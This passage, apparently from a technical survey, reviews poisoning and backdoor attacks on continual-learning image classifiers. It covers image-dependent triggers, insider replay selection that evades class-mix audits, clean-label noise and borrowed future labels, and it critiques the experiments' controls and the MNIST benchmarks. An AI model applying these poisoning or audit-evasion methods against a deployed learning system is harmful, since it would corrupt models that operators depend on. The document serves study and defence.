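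In the main experiments, the attacker treats the training images in three ways:

- About 25% get a random wrong label and a trigger that a neural network computes from the image itself.
- About 15% get a trigger computed from a different image but keep their correct label. These teach the classifier that a trigger works only on the image it was made for.
- The other 60% stay as they were.

Each trigger may change up to 5% of the pixels. To make the triggers vary, the attacker trains the trigger network $B$ with a penalty on pairs of images $x$ and $z$:

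$$\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert}{\lVert B(x)-B(z)\rVert}$$

The penalty is large when different images get similar triggers. During the poisoned task, the classifier associates the false labels with the triggers and still classifies test images without triggers correctly, so the operator sees nothing wrong. But the generator mostly fails to reproduce triggers that change with every image. In later tasks, it supplies mislabelled images without triggers, and the classifier starts to get the old task wrong.

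Kang and colleagues tested this explanation on split MNIST. With a fixed white square as the trigger, the generator put the square on almost the same share of images as in its training data. When the varying triggers were on 90% of the training images, only about 40% of the generated images had one. When they trained a new classifier on generated images, the backdoor's success rate was 100% with the square and zero with the varying triggers.

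The result for the white square suggests that a generator could also preserve the grey square that Umer and colleagues used against EWC in 2020, so replay could maintain a backdoor. However, Kang and colleagues tested a learner with a conditional generator. In deep generative replay, the saved classifier would also have to assign the false labels to the replayed images.

On split MNIST, the attack left accuracy on each new task near 100% but reduced accuracy on old tasks to about 25%. This took far more poison than the frame attacks did. With 15% mislabelled and 10% correctly labelled poison images, old-task accuracy fell to about 30%, but with 5% of each it stayed above 70%.

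The attack also reduced the benefit of replay on other datasets. When a learner trained on FashionMNIST (clothing images) and then MNIST, its final accuracy on the clothing task was 66% with clean replay, 17% with poisoned replay and 14% with no replay. The attack removed 49 of the 52 points that replay had added. On split CIFAR-10 it removed the entire benefit, and old-task accuracy fell to 0%. On split MNIST it removed roughly three-quarters of the benefit, so the attack looked somewhat weaker there than on these harder tests. Kang and colleagues also report increased forgetting on permuted MNIST and on ten tasks made from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

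When the attacker prepared the poison with a different network architecture from the learner's, 5% of each kind of poisoned image reduced old-task accuracy from 90% to 35%. This is hard to explain, because the same amount did much less damage when the architectures matched and the attacker knew more. Differences between the networks or between training runs might account for it, and repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

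As a control, Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels without adding triggers. From the second task on, accuracy on the current task fell below 20%, which an operator would notice at once. They also tried to clean the replayed images with an outlier detector set to discard 15%, 25% or 35% of them, but accuracy on old tasks in split MNIST still fell below 50% at every setting.

Counting the labels in each task is a simpler check that might have found the poison earlier. Kang and colleagues used a classifier trained on clean MNIST to compare the generated images with their labels, and found that about 24% did not match. If the attacker had only swapped labels within each pair of digits, most mismatches should have been within a pair, but those made up only about 5 of the 24 percentage points. The false labels may have come from all ten digits, in which case many would have been outside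 the current task and the count would have exposed them. The generated images may also have been too distorted to classify reliably. Publishing the false labels by task, and the mismatch rate for a clean generator, would show which explanation is right.

### Choosing which stored images return

An attacker can also interfere with replay without changing an image or a label. In the attack that Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, describe, an insider controls the program that selects stored images for replay. The operator monitors how many images return and how they divide among the classes, so the attacker has to keep the class mix close to normal. With $p_c$ as the share of class $c$, the attacker solves

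$$\max_p \sum_c u_c\,p_c \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad D(p,p_0)\le\delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the normal mix, and $u_c$ estimates the harm from replaying more of class $c$, based on the learner's recent loss on that class. $D$ measures the distance between the two mixes, and $\delta$ is the largest distance the audit allows. One version of the attack uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between class shares. With ten equally common classes and $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker could remove one class from replay and double another. The other version uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes the shares more smoothly across all classes.

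Sharshar and colleagues tested four replay methods on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CORe50, a set of everyday-object images. They used five random seeds for each result. On Split CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of basic experience replay fell from 50.4% to 29.3% with the Kullback–Leibler version of the attack and to 25.1% with the total variation version. The accuracy of ER-ACE, which is designed to reduce interference from new classes, fell from 65.2% to 34.2% and 32.3% respectively. Across all datasets and methods, the Kullback–Leibler version removed between 36% and 53% of the clean accuracy.

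The audit figures raise doubts about how the attack caused this damage. The standard setting replays 50 images at a time, so moving one image from one class to another changes total variation by about 0.02, a fifth of the allowance. But for ER-ACE on Split CIFAR-10, Sharshar and colleagues report that 95% of batches used at most 4% of the allowance, so the class mix in those batches must have matched the normal mix to within a fraction of one image. Either the reported figure does not match its definition, or most of the damage came from something other than the class mix. It may have come from the choice of images within each class, where the attack favours those with high loss, which an audit that only counts classes would not detect.

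The study didn't test MNIST or generative replay, so it can't confirm or contradict the MNIST results. Experiments on class-incremental split MNIST with stored images could look for the cause of the damage with little compute. The experimenter could change only the class mix in one set of runs and only the choice of images within each class in another, then compare both with random replay of the same number of images.

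## Poisoning without a trigger: making a learner forget or fail to learn

A backdoor harms only the images that carry its trigger, so the attacker has to alter the model's inputs after training. Other attacks need no access to test images. Some cause literal forgetting, lowering accuracy on ordinary images of an earlier task, and others make the model learn a later task badly. The experimenter measures both effects by testing a poisoned and a clean learner on the same unaltered images. Accuracy on those images is the only evidence that the attack worked, so the result can be meaningless if the clean learner's accuracy is already low.

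### Noise on the last task

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) attacked EWC and synaptic intelligence on both MNIST benchmarks, with five tasks in each. The attacker adds noise to every training image in the last task, whereas the backdoor attacks on EWC added poisoned images equal to 1% of a task. This attack leaves the labels correct, which makes it a clean-label attack. A small neural network computes the noise separately for each image and may change a pixel by at most 0.2, a fifth of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

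The attacker trains the noise network by repeating two steps. First, a copy of the victim model trains on the noisy images, with the same penalty on weight changes as the real learner, and the attacker saves its weights along the way. Then, from each saved point, the attacker takes one more training step, measures the loss on the target task and adjusts the noise to increase that loss. With $t$ as the target task and $N$ as the last one, the noise network learns to maximise

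$$L_t(w') - \sum_{k \neq t,\,N} K_k(w', w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights before the last task and $w'$ for the weights after training on noisy images. $L_t$ is the loss on the target task, and $K_k$ measures how far the model's outputs on task $k$ have moved. The subtracted terms are meant to limit damage to the other old tasks, and on permuted MNIST they did. Without an attack, EWC's accuracy on tasks 2 to 4 fell by an average of 1.3 points between learning each task and finishing the last task. The average drop was 7.2 points when the attacker left out the subtracted terms and 2.0 points when the attacker included them.

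Han and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the model as it stands before the last task and to the training data of every task, including old data that the operator is supposed to have discarded. The simulation also uses the learner's penalty, so the attacker must know or reproduce the importance values, which Liu and Ditzler's white-box attacker did not have.

### Permuted MNIST and the random-noise control

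Han and colleagues also trained learners on images with random noise, because any damage to the last task's images might increase forgetting. The table gives the learners' final accuracies on permuted MNIST, in per cent.

| Learner | Last task's images | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Clean | 80.59 | 88.17 | 93.06 | 95.58 | 95.20 |
| EWC | Clean | 90.29 | 94.93 | 95.70 | 96.23 | 97.00 |
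| EWC | Random noise | 86.57 | 93.56 | 92.73 | 96.87 | 96.17 |
| EWC | Attack on task 1 | 60.05 | 93.44 | 93.60 | 96.66 | 96.20 |
| EWC | Attack on task 2 | 90.54 | 56.25 | 94.86 | 96.39 | 96.19 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Clean | 91.02 | 96.05 | 95.29 | 96.58 | 97.17 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Random noise | 91.52 | 95.61 | 93.24 | 95.89 | 96.46 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Attack on task 1 | 51.90 | 93.64 | 93.86 | 95.92 | 95.89 |
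| Synaptic intelligence | Attack on task 2 | 85.84 | 56.18 | 90.13 | 91.83 | 96.2 |

The attack lowered EWC's accuracy on task 1 by 30 points, while random noise lowered it by fewer than 4. With synaptic intelligence, the attack lowered accuracy by 39 points and random noise did not lower it. The attacked EWC learner also did worse on task 1 than an unprotected, unattacked network. It still got 60% right on a ten-class task, so it had forgotten only part of the task.

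Random noise may be too weak a control. If its values are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, it changes a pixel by 0.1 on average, while the computed noise can change every pixel by the full 0.2. An experimenter could instead use each computed noise pattern with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the changes the same size but puts them in random positions.

The attack on task 2 is a better comparison because it used the same kind of noise with the same limit. EWC's accuracy on task 1 stayed at about 90% under that attack, so strong noise alone does not explain the damage to task 1. Synaptic intelligence shows the same contrast less clearly, since the attack on task 2 also lowered its accuracy on tasks 1, 3 and 4 by about 5 points. Han and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, but all four attacks lowered accuracy on the target task by 30 to 40 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

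When EWC was attacked, accuracy on the last task fell by less than a point, about the same as with random noise. Han and colleagues argue that an operator without old data can check only the accuracy on the new task, and so would miss the attack. But the operator can choose to keep a few old images for testing, even though EWC doesn't need them for training. A hundred images from task 1 would usually be enough to tell 90% accuracy from 60%.

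### Why the split MNIST results show little

On split MNIST, the learners had forgotten much of the earlier material before any attack.

| Learner | Last task's images | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Clean | 40.19 | 59.01 | 14.41 | 90.84 | 98.44 |
| EWC | Clean | 43.17 | 74.24 | 12.54 | 93.05 | 98.13 |
| EWC | Random noise | 41.32 | 64.59 | 16.60 | 86.76 | 98.03 |
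| EWC | Attack on task 1 | 38.25 | 58.43 | 15.96 | 95.92 | 97.73 |
| EWC | Attack on task 2 | 44.63 | 55.63 | 20.06 | 93.50 | 96.92 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Clean | 47.90 | 82.42 | 30.10 | 97.28 | 95.31 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Random noise | 46.43 | 79.19 | 31.16 | 97.33 | 95.31 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Attack on task 1 | 39.39 | 80.95 | 42.42 | 84.54 | 95.76 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Attack on task 2 | 45.77 | 77.67 | 42.48 | 83.48 | 95.51 |

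Han and colleagues required for their experiments that the learner reduce forgetting and that its accuracy on all past tasks be high, so that a drop on one of them stands out. Permuted MNIST meets both conditions. On split MNIST, EWC averaged 64.2% over the five tasks, only 3.6 points better than plain training. It scored 43% on task 1, so an attack that made the model guess on that task would have raised its accuracy to about 50%.

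The fall from 43.17% to 38.25% on task 1 is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and it is also small. Random noise accounts for 1.9 of the 4.9 points, and the remaining 3.1 points amount to 65 test images. All nine task 1 figures in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 2,115, so each almost certainly comes from a single network.

The clean average also suggests that they probably used domain-incremental split MNIST, where all tasks share two output units. It is close to the 63.95% that van de Ven and Tolias report for EWC in that condition, and far from the 98.64% they report when the model is given the task. Van de Ven and Tolias's standard error of 1.90 over 20 runs implies that one run typically differs from the average by about 8.5 points, so a difference of 3 or 5 points between two single runs is very weak evidence of a real effect.

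Task 2 is a better target, because EWC still scored 74% on it without an attack. The attack on task 2 reduced this to 55.6%, about 9 points below the result with random noise. But the attack on task 1 reduced the task 2 score almost as much, to 58.4%, and damaged task 2 three times as much as task 1. The damage was therefore not selective, as it was on permuted MNIST.

Han and colleagues explain the unstable results on the other tasks by the shapes that digits share, such as 1 with 7 and 3 with 8. Changing the weights for one pair would then affect other pairs too. The clean results support part of this explanation. With two shared outputs, the model learns in the last task to answer "first digit" for an 8 and "second digit" for a 9. A 4 looks rather like a 9 and a 5 somewhat like an 8, so the model should get both digits of task 3 wrong. In task 4, a 6 resembles an 8 and a 7 resembles a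 9, so it should get both digits right. EWC scored 13% on task 3 and 93% on task 4, and the unprotected network shows the same pattern.

But if accuracy on an old pair depends largely on which of its digits look like an 8 or a 9, it is a poor measure of what the model remembers. Noise on the 8s and 9s could then raise or lower the old scores without erasing anything the model had learned. The explanation also depends on the tasks sharing outputs, since with separate heads the model cannot give a 4 the answer meant for a 9. Running the same attack with separate heads would give EWC a baseline near 99% without poisoning and show whether the similar shapes still matter.

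### Imitating the effect of false labels

Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, derived a clean-label attack from label flipping. In label flipping, the attacker adds mislabelled images from the target task to the training data for later tasks, and training on them moves the weights in a direction that harms performance on the target task. In the clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the correct labels but alters images from the current task until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

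Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on falsely labelled target images, and $g_p$ the gradient on altered current images with correct labels. The attacker changes the pixels to maximise

$$\frac{g_p \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. The attacker needs the model's current weights and images from the target task, but never puts target images into the training data. The limit on each pixel is 0.1, half of what Han and colleagues allowed.

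Gradients matched at a single point may not stay matched, because the weights change during training. PACOL, Liu and Ditzler's 2023 attack, therefore optimises the altered images at a series of points along a simulated training run. Liu and Ditzler describe the 2022 attack as their own earlier work.

The two studies used rotated MNIST instead of permuted MNIST, but both benchmarks have the same ten digits in every task. The table gives task 1 accuracy in per cent. Li and Ditzler poisoned tasks 2 to 5 at 10% and averaged five runs, while Liu and Ditzler poisoned tasks 4 and 5 at 5% and averaged ten. The 2023 clean-label figures are for the attacker who knows the model's weights.

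| Study | Learner | Clean baseline | Clean-label attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EWC | 73.2 | 68.1 | 34.0 |
| 2022 | Online EWC | 67.5 | 59.1 | 25.0 |
| 2022 | Synaptic intelligence | 59.0 | 48.9 | 27.0 |
| 2023 | EWC | 63.2 | 55.7 | 33.0 |
| 2023 | Online EWC | 64.8 | 52.3 | 32.4 |
| 2023 | Synaptic intelligence | 54.5 | 42.4 | 21.4 |

Label flipping did far more damage than the clean-label attack for the same number of poisoned images. Even at a 20% poisoning rate in the 2022 study, the clean-label attack did less damage, and EWC scored 67.1% on task 1. With 1% of the data poisoned in the 2023 study, the clean-label attack lowered EWC's score from 63.2% to 59.7%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

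The learners were also weak before the attack. In the 2023 study, EWC without poisoning scored only 65.9% on task 5, which it had just learned, so forgetting can't explain the low score. The penalty on weight changes may have been too strong for the model to learn new tasks properly. An attack on a better-tuned learner could do more damage or less.

Li and Ditzler also tested on MNIST Fellowship, a sequence of three datasets containing digits, clothing and other handwritten characters. With a 10% budget, the clean-label attack reduced EWC's accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 56.3%, and label flipping reduced it to 4.8%. The results at 20% are unreliable because EWC and online EWC have identical accuracies and confidence intervals on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

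### Split MNIST with generative replay

On split MNIST, Liu and Ditzler attacked only one learner, deep generative replay. The next table gives the task 1 accuracies they reported, in per cent. The clean-label attacker again knew the model's weights.

| Benchmark | Clean baseline | Clean-label, 1% | Clean-label, 3% | Flipping, 1% | Flipping, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
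| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 22.9 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN | 71.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 |

On split MNIST, a clean-label attack with a 1% budget lowered accuracy on task 1 by 15 points, even though pixel changes were limited to only about 0.06. This is better evidence for forgetting on split MNIST than the EWC results, because the learner still remembered the task before the attack. The poisoned tasks contain no 0s or 1s, so the damage doesn't depend on task 1's digits reappearing.

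On rotated MNIST, accuracy on the last task rose from 94.5% without poisoning to 97.0% under the clean-label attack at 1%, with confidence intervals of about a tenth of a point. With label flipping, it was 94.7%. A few altered images are unlikely to help that much, so the clean-label runs may have used different training settings from the unpoisoned runs. If so, those settings may explain part of the fall in accuracy on task 1. The split MNIST results have no such discrepancy.

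On split MNIST with a 5% budget, task 1 accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker knew the weights and 63.7% when the attacker knew neither the weights nor the architecture. This small difference could mean that the poison transfers well between networks, or that much of the damage doesn't depend on carefully matching gradients. A control that added random noise of the same size to the same number of images would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study has one.

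Label flipping with 1% of the data poisoned cut generative replay's accuracy on rotated MNIST by 44 points. This is surprising because the generator's imitations of task 1 images far outweighed the poisoned images in training. EWC lost only 2 points with the same percentage poisoned. Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable, but the two learners used different networks and had very different baselines. Replay's accuracy may have fallen so far because the model learned to tell real images from imitations. It could then misclassify real task 1 images while still classifying imitations correctly, and the test set contains only real images. Testing the poisoned model on the generator's imitations would check this.

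### Wrong answers and lost knowledge

Accuracy on ordinary images can fall even though the model still distinguishes the classes. In two-class tasks, Liu and Ditzler flip a label by replacing it with the other one. With 5% of the data flipped, generative replay scored 4.3% on task 1 of split MNIST, which is to tell 0s from 1s. If the model was choosing between only two outputs, it still separated the digits but labelled most 0s as 1s and most 1s as 0s, so swapping its two answers would raise its accuracy to about 96%.

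With ten classes, a model that had completely forgotten the digits would still guess correctly about 10% of the time, so the 4.8% on MNIST Fellowship also suggests that EWC had learned to avoid the right answer. The clean-label attacks in these studies left accuracy well above chance, which fits partial forgetting better, although a table of the model's answers would still be useful. The operator needs to know whether the model has forgotten a task or consistently swapped its answers, because relearning a task requires new training, while a consistent swap may need only a change at the output.

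### Detecting the altered data

Clean-label poison is harder to filter out than mislabelled images. In Liu and Ditzler's tests on rotated MNIST, the class-average filter could discard 5% of the data, and it caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the clean-label poison. Discarding 5% of the images at random would catch 5% of the poison.

On split CIFAR-10, a filter detected some of the poison. The filter was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, applied to the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer. It caught 34% of the clean-label poison when allowed to discard 1% of the data and 58% when allowed to discard 5%. A study that calls its attack stealthy should therefore name the filters the attack evades.

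An operator can also monitor the weights for signs of poisoning. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* groups the attacks of Han and colleagues and of Li and Ditzler with BrainWash, a later attack on harder images. It proposes a score based on the last two weight updates. The score removes the influence of earlier tasks, so a high value suggests that one of the two latest tasks was poisoned. The operator then restores the weights from before both updates. In tests with 100 tasks made from colour photographs, 10 of them poisoned, the method detected every attack.

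The same paper proves that, in a simplified linear setting, this defence brings the final error towards zero as the sequence grows, provided the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed. But if the attacker can shift the data in a constant fraction of tasks, in some cases no method based on penalising weight changes can guarantee that result. We can infer little from either result about a sequence of five MNIST tasks. Discarding two of them would lose 40% of the training. The first proof also relies on the assumption that one set of weights suits every task, which is false for a linear model when each task shuffles the pixels differently.

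### Labels borrowed from a future task

Kluss and Bunzel poison one training step so that the model has trouble learning a later step whose data is clean. Their simplest method, label exchange, gives every image in the poisoned step the label of a class that appears only in a later step.

The experiment presented MNIST as ten steps, with one digit per step in ascending order. If the attacker labels all the 2s as 9s, the model learns to link the label 9 with the shape of a 2 before it sees any real 9s. The attacker needs only the current step's data, a label from a later step, and the knowledge that the system learns continually.

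Label exchange requires classes that the tasks do not share. In ordinary permuted MNIST, the first task already contains real 9s, so labelling a 2 as 9 in a later task is just a false label. Domain-incremental split MNIST gives each task different digits but uses the same two outputs for every pair, so a 2 labelled 9 becomes a "second digit", as if the attacker had labelled it 3. Label exchange therefore suits the class-incremental condition, where it could also work on permuted MNIST because each digit under each shuffle is a separate class.

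The attack also requires software that accepts a label before its scheduled step. Kluss and Bunzel needed several attempts to get around the automatic sorting and checks in Avalanche, the continual learning library they used. Because the attack relabels the whole step, counting the labels would expose it immediately. They leave attacks on small subsets to future work.

The MNIST experiments used only iCaRL, which stores example images and assigns a new image to the class whose examples it most resembles on average. They covered all 36 combinations of a poisoned step and a later victim, starting from the second step, with ten attacked and ten clean runs for each. Label exchange lowered accuracy on the victim digit in every combination, by up to 62 points. The size of the drop had no clear relationship to the distance between the two steps.

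A second attack keeps the current label but replaces the images with those of a future class, so the model sees 9s labelled 2. It lowered iCaRL's accuracy on that future class by up to 60 points, and it worked best when the first step was poisoned and the future class came much later. Kluss and Bunzel infer that early timing matters. But they used only one order of digits, so an early step always meant a low digit, and the shapes of the particular digits could also explain the result. Running the sequence in reverse would separate the effect of timing from that of shape.

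On Split CIFAR-10, they added ER-ACE and DER, which gives each new step its own feature extractor and freezes the old ones. The victim was always the next class. They also tested four attacks that alter images slightly without changing labels. "Attraction" moves the images towards another class's label, and "repulsion" moves them away from it. The attacker applies either one to the victim's own images or to those of the previous step. The table shows how accuracy on the victim class changed across eight pairs of steps.

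| Attack | DER | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Down by up to 40 points | Strongly down, except for one class | Strongly down, except for one class |
| Image exchange | Up for the first pair, then about the same | Down in part | Down in part |
| Attraction, victim's own images | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Attraction, previous step | About the same | Slightly down in 5 pairs, up by over 20 points in 1 | Up in 5 pairs, down in 3 |
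| Repulsion, victim's own images | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception |
| Repulsion, previous step | Down in 4 pairs, strongly up in 1 | Mostly the same, strongly up in 1 | Up in 2 pairs, down in 1 |

The most damaging attacks alter the target task's own training images, so they are ordinary data poisoning. When the attacker altered only the previous step and kept its labels, the attack often left the next class unharmed or improved it. Label exchange is the clearest evidence that poison can obstruct a future task whose own data is clean. Image exchange had mixed effects on the next class but increased forgetting of the poisoned class for all three learners, by up to about 25 points.

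The baseline for such an attack is an unpoisoned model's accuracy just after it has learned the victim task. Split MNIST is more useful here than in tests of forgetting, because even EWC in the class-incremental condition does well on the pair of digits it has just learned. An experimenter could therefore label 2s as 9 in the second task and measure accuracy on 9s right after the fifth. A second set of runs, with the same 2s labelled as 8, would show whether the specific wrong label causes the damage, since any general harm from losing the 2s should affect the 9s equally in both sets.

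## What the two benchmarks hide or exaggerate

Some peculiarities of permuted and split MNIST affect even carefully run attack studies. Researchers in continual learning have criticised both benchmarks since at least 2018, mainly for making learners look better than they are. An easy benchmark can also make an attack look more or less effective than it is, depending on what makes the benchmark easy. In addition, the edges of MNIST images are almost always black. This matters more for security than for ordinary tests of forgetting, because it affects how a network learns a trigger and how well a defence appears to work.

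### Five requirements for a fair test

Farquhar and Gal argue that a test of continual learning should meet five requirements, or state clearly which ones it drops:

- Images from later tasks resemble those from earlier tasks closely enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes them for old classes.
- All tasks share one output head.
- The model isn't told at test time which task an image comes from.
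- The learner can't retrain freely on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

They illustrate these with a Mars rover that drives from one kind of terrain to another. It uses the same motors everywhere, and new ground looks confusingly like old ground. Permuted MNIST would be like randomly rewiring all the rover's sensors whenever the terrain changed.

Class-incremental split MNIST is the simplest test they found that meets all five requirements. EWC fails it, and so does variational continual learning (VCL), a related method that carries a probability distribution over each weight from task to task. A learner that replayed generated images averaged 96% accuracy.

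Among the attack studies, Umer and Polikar's class-incremental tests of generative replay on split MNIST come closest to meeting these requirements. The 2020 attack on EWC does not meet them, because its permuted tasks do not resemble one another and its split tasks almost certainly had separate heads. A fairer benchmark would not have fixed that experiment, because EWC fails on such a benchmark even without an attack.

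### Why dissimilar tasks are easier to remember

Farquhar and Gal also offer an explanation for the good results on permuted MNIST. For each output unit $k$, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the unit's score is

$$p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 sees its first 7 and is 99% sure that it is a 1. The gradient for the wrong answer is 0.99, so training changes the weights sharply. If the model were only 30% sure, the gradient would be 0.3.

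The penalty that protects old tasks doesn't depend on how confident the model is about a new image, but the gradients from the new task do. Early in a new task, confident wrong predictions produce large gradients that overwhelm the penalty, while less confident ones produce smaller gradients that leave it with more influence. The shuffled digits in permuted MNIST are unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model is less confident and the penalty works unusually well.

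They tested this by training VCL on one task and then measuring its predictions and gradients at the start of a second. The two tasks were either the digits 0 to 4 followed by the digits 5 to 9, or ordinary MNIST followed by shuffled MNIST. The average entropy of the predictions, which is zero when a model is certain, was 0.003 for the new digits and 0.453 for the shuffled images. If they used natural logarithms, an even spread over ten classes would give 2.30, so the model was still far from guessing on the shuffled images. The last-layer gradients, averaged over 100 runs, were much larger for the new digits.

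Gradient size is only part of the explanation. When they multiplied VCL's penalty by 10, 100 or 1,000 on class-incremental split MNIST, accuracy did not improve significantly. They suggest that the penalty also pushes the weights in the wrong direction. Hsu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the benchmark from different evidence. Their simple baselines generally did at least as well on permuted MNIST as on split MNIST, even though the permuted version had more tasks and more classes.

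This ease of remembering can make attacks look more damaging, because accuracy without an attack is high and has further to fall. But a backdoor may also look weaker than it would on tasks that resemble one another. A penalty that works unusually well should also limit the weight changes that poisoned images cause, and a trigger learned on one shuffle may not transfer well to images under another.

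### What separate heads conceal

Separate heads make a model seem to remember old digits better than it does. After four tasks of split MNIST, a model with one shared head may label a 1 as a 7 because it was trained on 7s more recently. With separate heads, it can only answer 0 or 1 for that image, and it may still choose correctly.

Separate output heads for each task usually make a backdoor look weaker, because the trigger can affect task 1 only through the hidden layers. An attack that fails with separate heads might succeed in a system with a shared head.

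Separate heads also exaggerate the threat from some attacks. Farquhar and Gal point out that if the system always knows the task, the operator can usually train a separate classifier for each one. Five separate classifiers would share no weights, so poison in task 5 could not affect task 1. The extra storage would be trivial for the small networks used on MNIST. Attacks on multi-headed learners therefore matter most when the operator has a reason to share weights, such as limited memory or too little data to train each classifier alone.

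Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, repeats both criticisms and adds that researchers have often recognised them in recent years. He also questions how often the standard setting occurs in practice, since real robots rarely receive their data in clearly separated tasks. Clear boundaries help an attacker poison exactly the last task, but they also help an operator discard a suspect task, so it isn't obvious which side would lose more without them.

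VCL did well on class-incremental split MNIST when it could also train on 40 stored images from each task, but the stored images alone produced almost all of the benefit. An attack on that combined learner would reveal little about the method that protects the weights, so an attack study should run each part separately.

### Saturation and the harder variants

Split MNIST with separate heads is now so easy that accuracy no longer distinguishes good learners from mediocre ones. In an extreme example from *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, a VCL network with a single hidden layer of 200 units averaged 98.5% accuracy but used only about one hidden unit per task. Training had in effect switched off the other 195, and removing them did not change the predictions.

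Spare capacity could make a backdoor look stealthier. A network with unused units can learn a trigger without giving up anything it needs for clean images, so clean accuracy stays high. But the trigger may end up in units that earlier tasks don't use, which would make it less likely to affect those tasks. EWC doesn't switch units off as VCL does, so the VCL result can't settle the question for EWC. An experimenter could attack the same learner with 25, 100 and 400 units per layer and see whether clean accuracy and attack success change together.

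Because results on both benchmarks had saturated, Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) introduced harder versions in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*. The harder versions require a shared output head and limit how many old images a learner may replay. PermutedMNIST-Hard has ten tasks and allows 200 images from each of the two most recent past tasks. SplitMNIST-Hard allows 40 images, from the most recent past task only.

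The number of old tasks a network can replay matters more than the number of images it replays from each. On ordinary permuted MNIST, an unprotected network stayed accurate when it could replay 200 images from every old task, but its accuracy fell below 60% when it could replay only two old tasks, however many images it had from each.

PermutedMNIST-Hard looks useful for testing attacks if the learner is good enough. After ten tasks, an unprotected network averaged 40% accuracy, VCL 78% and the best of the new methods 89%. The gap between VCL and the new methods was larger on task 1, the usual target of attacks, where VCL fell to about 50% and the new methods stayed at 80% to 85%. An attack could therefore lower accuracy much further on the new methods than on VCL.

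SplitMNIST-Hard is a poor choice for the same purpose. Without any attack, VCL's average was 66% after three tasks, 82% after four and 64% after five. Melo and colleagues attribute the swings to the shapes of the digits. A 5 and a 6 are round like a 0, and a 4 and a 7 consist of straight lines like a 1, so the third task reverses the model's answers on task 1 and the fourth restores them. Han and colleagues met the same difficulty in their attack on EWC. A benchmark that is harder for the learner can therefore hide an attack, because the baseline is lower and less stable.

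### What small tests are good for

Melo and colleagues still defend the MNIST benchmarks because they are simple and need little compute. These are good reasons to keep using them in attack studies, where most open questions need more controls and more seeds. Farquhar and Gal argue that harder images don't fix a badly designed test. When they replaced the digits with photographs of clothing but kept a separate output head for each task, every method still looked similar.

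Small tests also let an experimenter isolate one variable. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) studied when forgetting harms performance. They shuffled the labels as well as the pixels in each permuted MNIST task, so that learning one task would help less with another, and repeated the first task in every other position in the sequence. Any benefit from remembering should then come mainly from the repeated task.

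Shuffling the labels between tasks would also help to explain how a backdoor reaches an earlier task. On permuted MNIST with a shared head, output 0 normally stands for the digit 0 in every task. With shuffled labels, it might stand for a 3 in task 5 and a 0 in task 1. Suppose an attacker poisons task 5 by labelling triggered images as output 0. If the model then classifies most triggered task 1 images as 0, the trigger has become linked to the output unit, whereas if it classifies most of them as 3, the trigger has become linked to features of the digit 3. The experimenter would first have to check that the learner still works with shuffled labels, because EWC may need the labels to stay the same across tasks.

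Kumar and colleagues also object to how researchers measure forgetting. They compared a learner that could store a million images with one that could store only 1,000. The second forgot tasks that never returned, but both were about equally accurate on the data they received. Forgetting old inputs does no harm if they never come back. Standard MNIST tests weight every old task equally, so they may overstate the harm from an attack that only causes forgetting. The objection applies less to a backdoor, because the attacker may be able to submit old kinds of input whenever they choose.

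### How black pixels free a trigger from EWC

MNIST digits sit near the centre of the image, and the corner pixels are almost always zero. The consequence described below is derived from EWC's equations and still needs an experiment to confirm it.

The first hidden layer of a fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel and hidden unit. Before the activation function, hidden unit $k$ has the value

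$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is pixel $j$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight and $b_k$ is a constant. If $\delta_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z_k$, the gradient for the weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \delta_k\,x_j$$

When $x_j$ is zero in every training image, this gradient is zero and the weight never moves from its random starting value. The same factor appears in the Fisher information. With $d_{n,k}$ as the derivative of the log-probability for image $n$ with respect to $z_k$,

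$$F_{kj} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_{n,k}^2\,x_{n,j}^2 = 0$$

EWC therefore places no penalty on changing this weight.

On split MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every task. If an attacker adds a square of brightness $g$ to the set of corner pixels $P$, the value of each hidden unit changes by

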